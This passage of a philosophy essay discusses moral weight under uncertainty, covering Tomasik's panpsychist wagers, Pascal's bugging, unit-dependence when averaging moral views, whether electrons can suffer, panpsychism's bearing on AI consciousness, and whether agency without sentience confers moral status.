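Tomasik suggests a practical compromise. He would give about 10% of his resources to higher animals, 25% to insects and similar creatures, 40% to digital minds that may exist in the far future, and 25% to the most speculative possibilities, including physics. This compromise requires setting aside the expected value principle, which on his figures would give physics nearly all the weight. He instead bases the percentages on how seriously he takes each outlook.

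### Tiny chances

One could resist such conclusions by ignoring chances below a certain size. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo favours considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering and giving priority to those more likely to matter. He thinks plants and nematodes have a low but non-zero chance of sentience, so whether to consider them depends on what counts as negligible. In his later work he calls the threat that tiny creatures will swamp other moral concerns "Pascal's bugging", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to believe in God. He says he shouldn't devote his life to looking after the microbes on his body, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find his basis for this unclear.

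Ignoring small chances isn't always reasonable, because they can add up. Suppose each of ten thousand flats in a building due for demolition has an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of having somebody inside. The chance that at least one person is in the building is then about 63%. Hydrogen atoms are different because they are all alike, so presumably either all of them feel something or none do. If the chance that they do is one in a trillion, it remains one in a trillion however many atoms there are. Ignoring that chance is therefore much more defensible than ignoring the small chance that each flat is occupied.

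This doesn't help people who take panpsychism seriously. Someone who finds the arguments from physics or the origin of consciousness even slightly convincing can hardly put the chance that electrons feel something as low as one in a trillion. Tomasik agrees that we should generally be suspicious of wagers on remote possibilities, but says panpsychism now seems to him to follow from his other beliefs.

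Tomasik himself raises a subtler difficulty. He regards panpsychism as a moral attitude towards physical processes, not a factual claim that might be true or false, and different moral attitudes may have no common unit of value. The result of averaging across them can then depend on which unit is used. As an invented example, suppose you give equal weight to two attitudes, one on which a person matters as much as ten ants and another on which a person matters as much as a million. Measured in people, an ant is worth either 0.1 or 0.000001, which averages to about 0.05, so a thousand ants are worth about fifty people. Measured in ants, a person is worth either ten or a million, which averages to about 500,000, so one person is worth far more than a thousand ants.

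Both calculations use the same probabilities, but the answer depends on which creature serves as the unit. This problem arises when the doubt is about what matters as well as about the facts. It would go away if the only doubt were factual, such as how intense an ant's pain is on a scale that everyone accepted. Many people who wonder about electrons have both kinds of doubt, so they can't simply multiply probabilities by moral weights.

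### What would be good for an electron?

In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding agrees that nobody can definitively rule out suffering in bacteria or in the simplest physical processes. But failing to rule something out isn't evidence for it. If a crab tends a wound or behaves differently after a painkiller, that is some reason to attribute pain to the crab and not to a stone. Nothing comparable distinguishes a suffering electron from a contented or unfeeling one, since all three would move in the same way. Birch's threshold excludes electrons for this reason, whereas it may exclude spiders because too little research has been done on them.

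There is also a problem about what to do. An electron moves away from other electrons and towards protons. Tomasik suggests that any force on a particle might be a sign that it is dissatisfied with its present state, but one could just as easily suppose that it enjoys being on the move. He considers it about equally likely that happiness outweighs suffering in physics as the reverse. If both possibilities are equally large, creating more matter has an expected value of

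0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

Tomasik answers that further thought might reveal that the chances aren't equal, and that some people think suffering matters more than happiness. If suffering matters twice as much, the result becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, which is a reason to prefer a universe with less going on.

The second answer is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to treat matter that already exists. Tomasik wonders whether processes in the sun might be more painful than those in asteroids, in which case a future civilisation could speed up the conversion of the sun into heavier elements. No observation seems able to show whether this would relieve suffering or do great harm. He isn't sure that people who want to reduce suffering should publicise the issue, because others might decide that physical processes are mostly happy and try to create more of them.

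### What panpsychism adds

Panpsychism leaves most of these doubts unresolved. According to *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, the moral implications of panpsychism depend on which things are conscious, what sort of consciousness matters morally, and what sort each thing has. Panpsychists agree on only part of the answer to the first of these questions. A micropsychist who thinks that electrons have experience can deny that carrots do, and that an electron's experience is ever pleasant or unpleasant.

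Even if electrons have moral standing, people may rarely be able to harm them. Chopping a carrot, for example, rearranges its particles without destroying any electrons. *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism* (2024) concludes that panpsychism probably expands the moral circle a great deal but probably has little practical significance. Zakeri, in *What are the Ethical Implications of Panpsychism?*, similarly argues that the moral status of particles need not have practical consequences.

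Panpsychism also does little to settle the current dispute over whether AI systems are conscious. In *What does panpsychism entail about AI consciousness?*, Robert Long answers "surprisingly little", because contemporary panpsychists are describing the basic relationship between matter and consciousness. A computer's particles may have experience whether or not the program running on it does, so we would still need something like integrated information theory to decide whether the program has experience.

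Some philosophers see a threat to panpsychism itself. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if everything is conscious and some things lack moral status, consciousness can't be enough for moral status. The obvious reply is that only experiences that feel good or bad count. Morozov (2025), in a Russian article, considers this reply and three others, and finds that each either has counterintuitive implications or weakens the motivation for panpsychism. The worry about motivation is serious for the obvious reply, because a panpsychist who argues that experience can't come from matter without any must then explain how pain can come from experiences that aren't painful. But this may be easier to explain, since painful and painless experiences both involve feeling.

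### Could agency matter without experience?

Something might matter morally because it has goals, even if it feels nothing. According to Dung, most philosophers accept that sentience is sufficient for moral status, but fewer think it is necessary, and several have recently expressed sympathy for the view that some kind of agency would also be enough. He doesn't endorse this view, but he asks what kind of agency would be required. Minimal goals can't be enough, because a thing can seek some states and avoid others without its interests mattering to it. The ability to plan creates long-term interests that death would frustrate, but a goal doesn't matter more just because it lies further in the future. Reflection is more promising, because a being that examines its goals and decides to endorse them seems to care about them.

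Ordinary respect for other people's choices gives the agency view some support. Suppose a novelist wants to finish a book that is making her miserable. Her friends could make her happier by hiding the manuscript, but most of us think they should respect her wish. If her wish counts for more than how she feels, perhaps it would still count if she felt nothing. Someone who thinks sentience is necessary can answer that the wish counts only because the book matters to her, and that nothing could matter to her if she had no experiences. On this view, a program could label its goals "endorsed" without caring about any of them. Defenders of the agency view can ask what caring adds if the program also revises its plans, makes sacrifices for its goals and objects when people interfere. Replying that caring has to feel like something assumes what the two sides disagree about.

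The agency view also needs a demanding definition of agency. If anything with a goal had interests, and anything optimal for a goal had that goal, then a rock would have an interest in staying as it is, and it would be wrong to thwart that interest.

In the self-described speculative essay *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, Pumo makes agency the basis of all moral value and asks whether repeatedly beating a chess program would then be equivalent to torture. Pumo answers that agents benefit from having more choices, not from getting a reward signal. On this account, the number of agents doesn't outweigh everything else, because agency doesn't simply add up. If all the cells of a human body were separated and each kept alive in its own box, with every option that a single cell can use, they would never have the options open to one person, however many boxes there were.

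Pumo holds that the easier an agent is to copy, the less the survival of any one copy matters, though copies that go on to live different lives become different individuals. This neatly stops vast numbers of simple agents from outweighing a person, but it makes an individual's importance depend too much on what else exists. If a machine could duplicate people, it would be strange to say that rescuing a drowning woman had become less urgent because someone had just made an exact copy of her on the shore.
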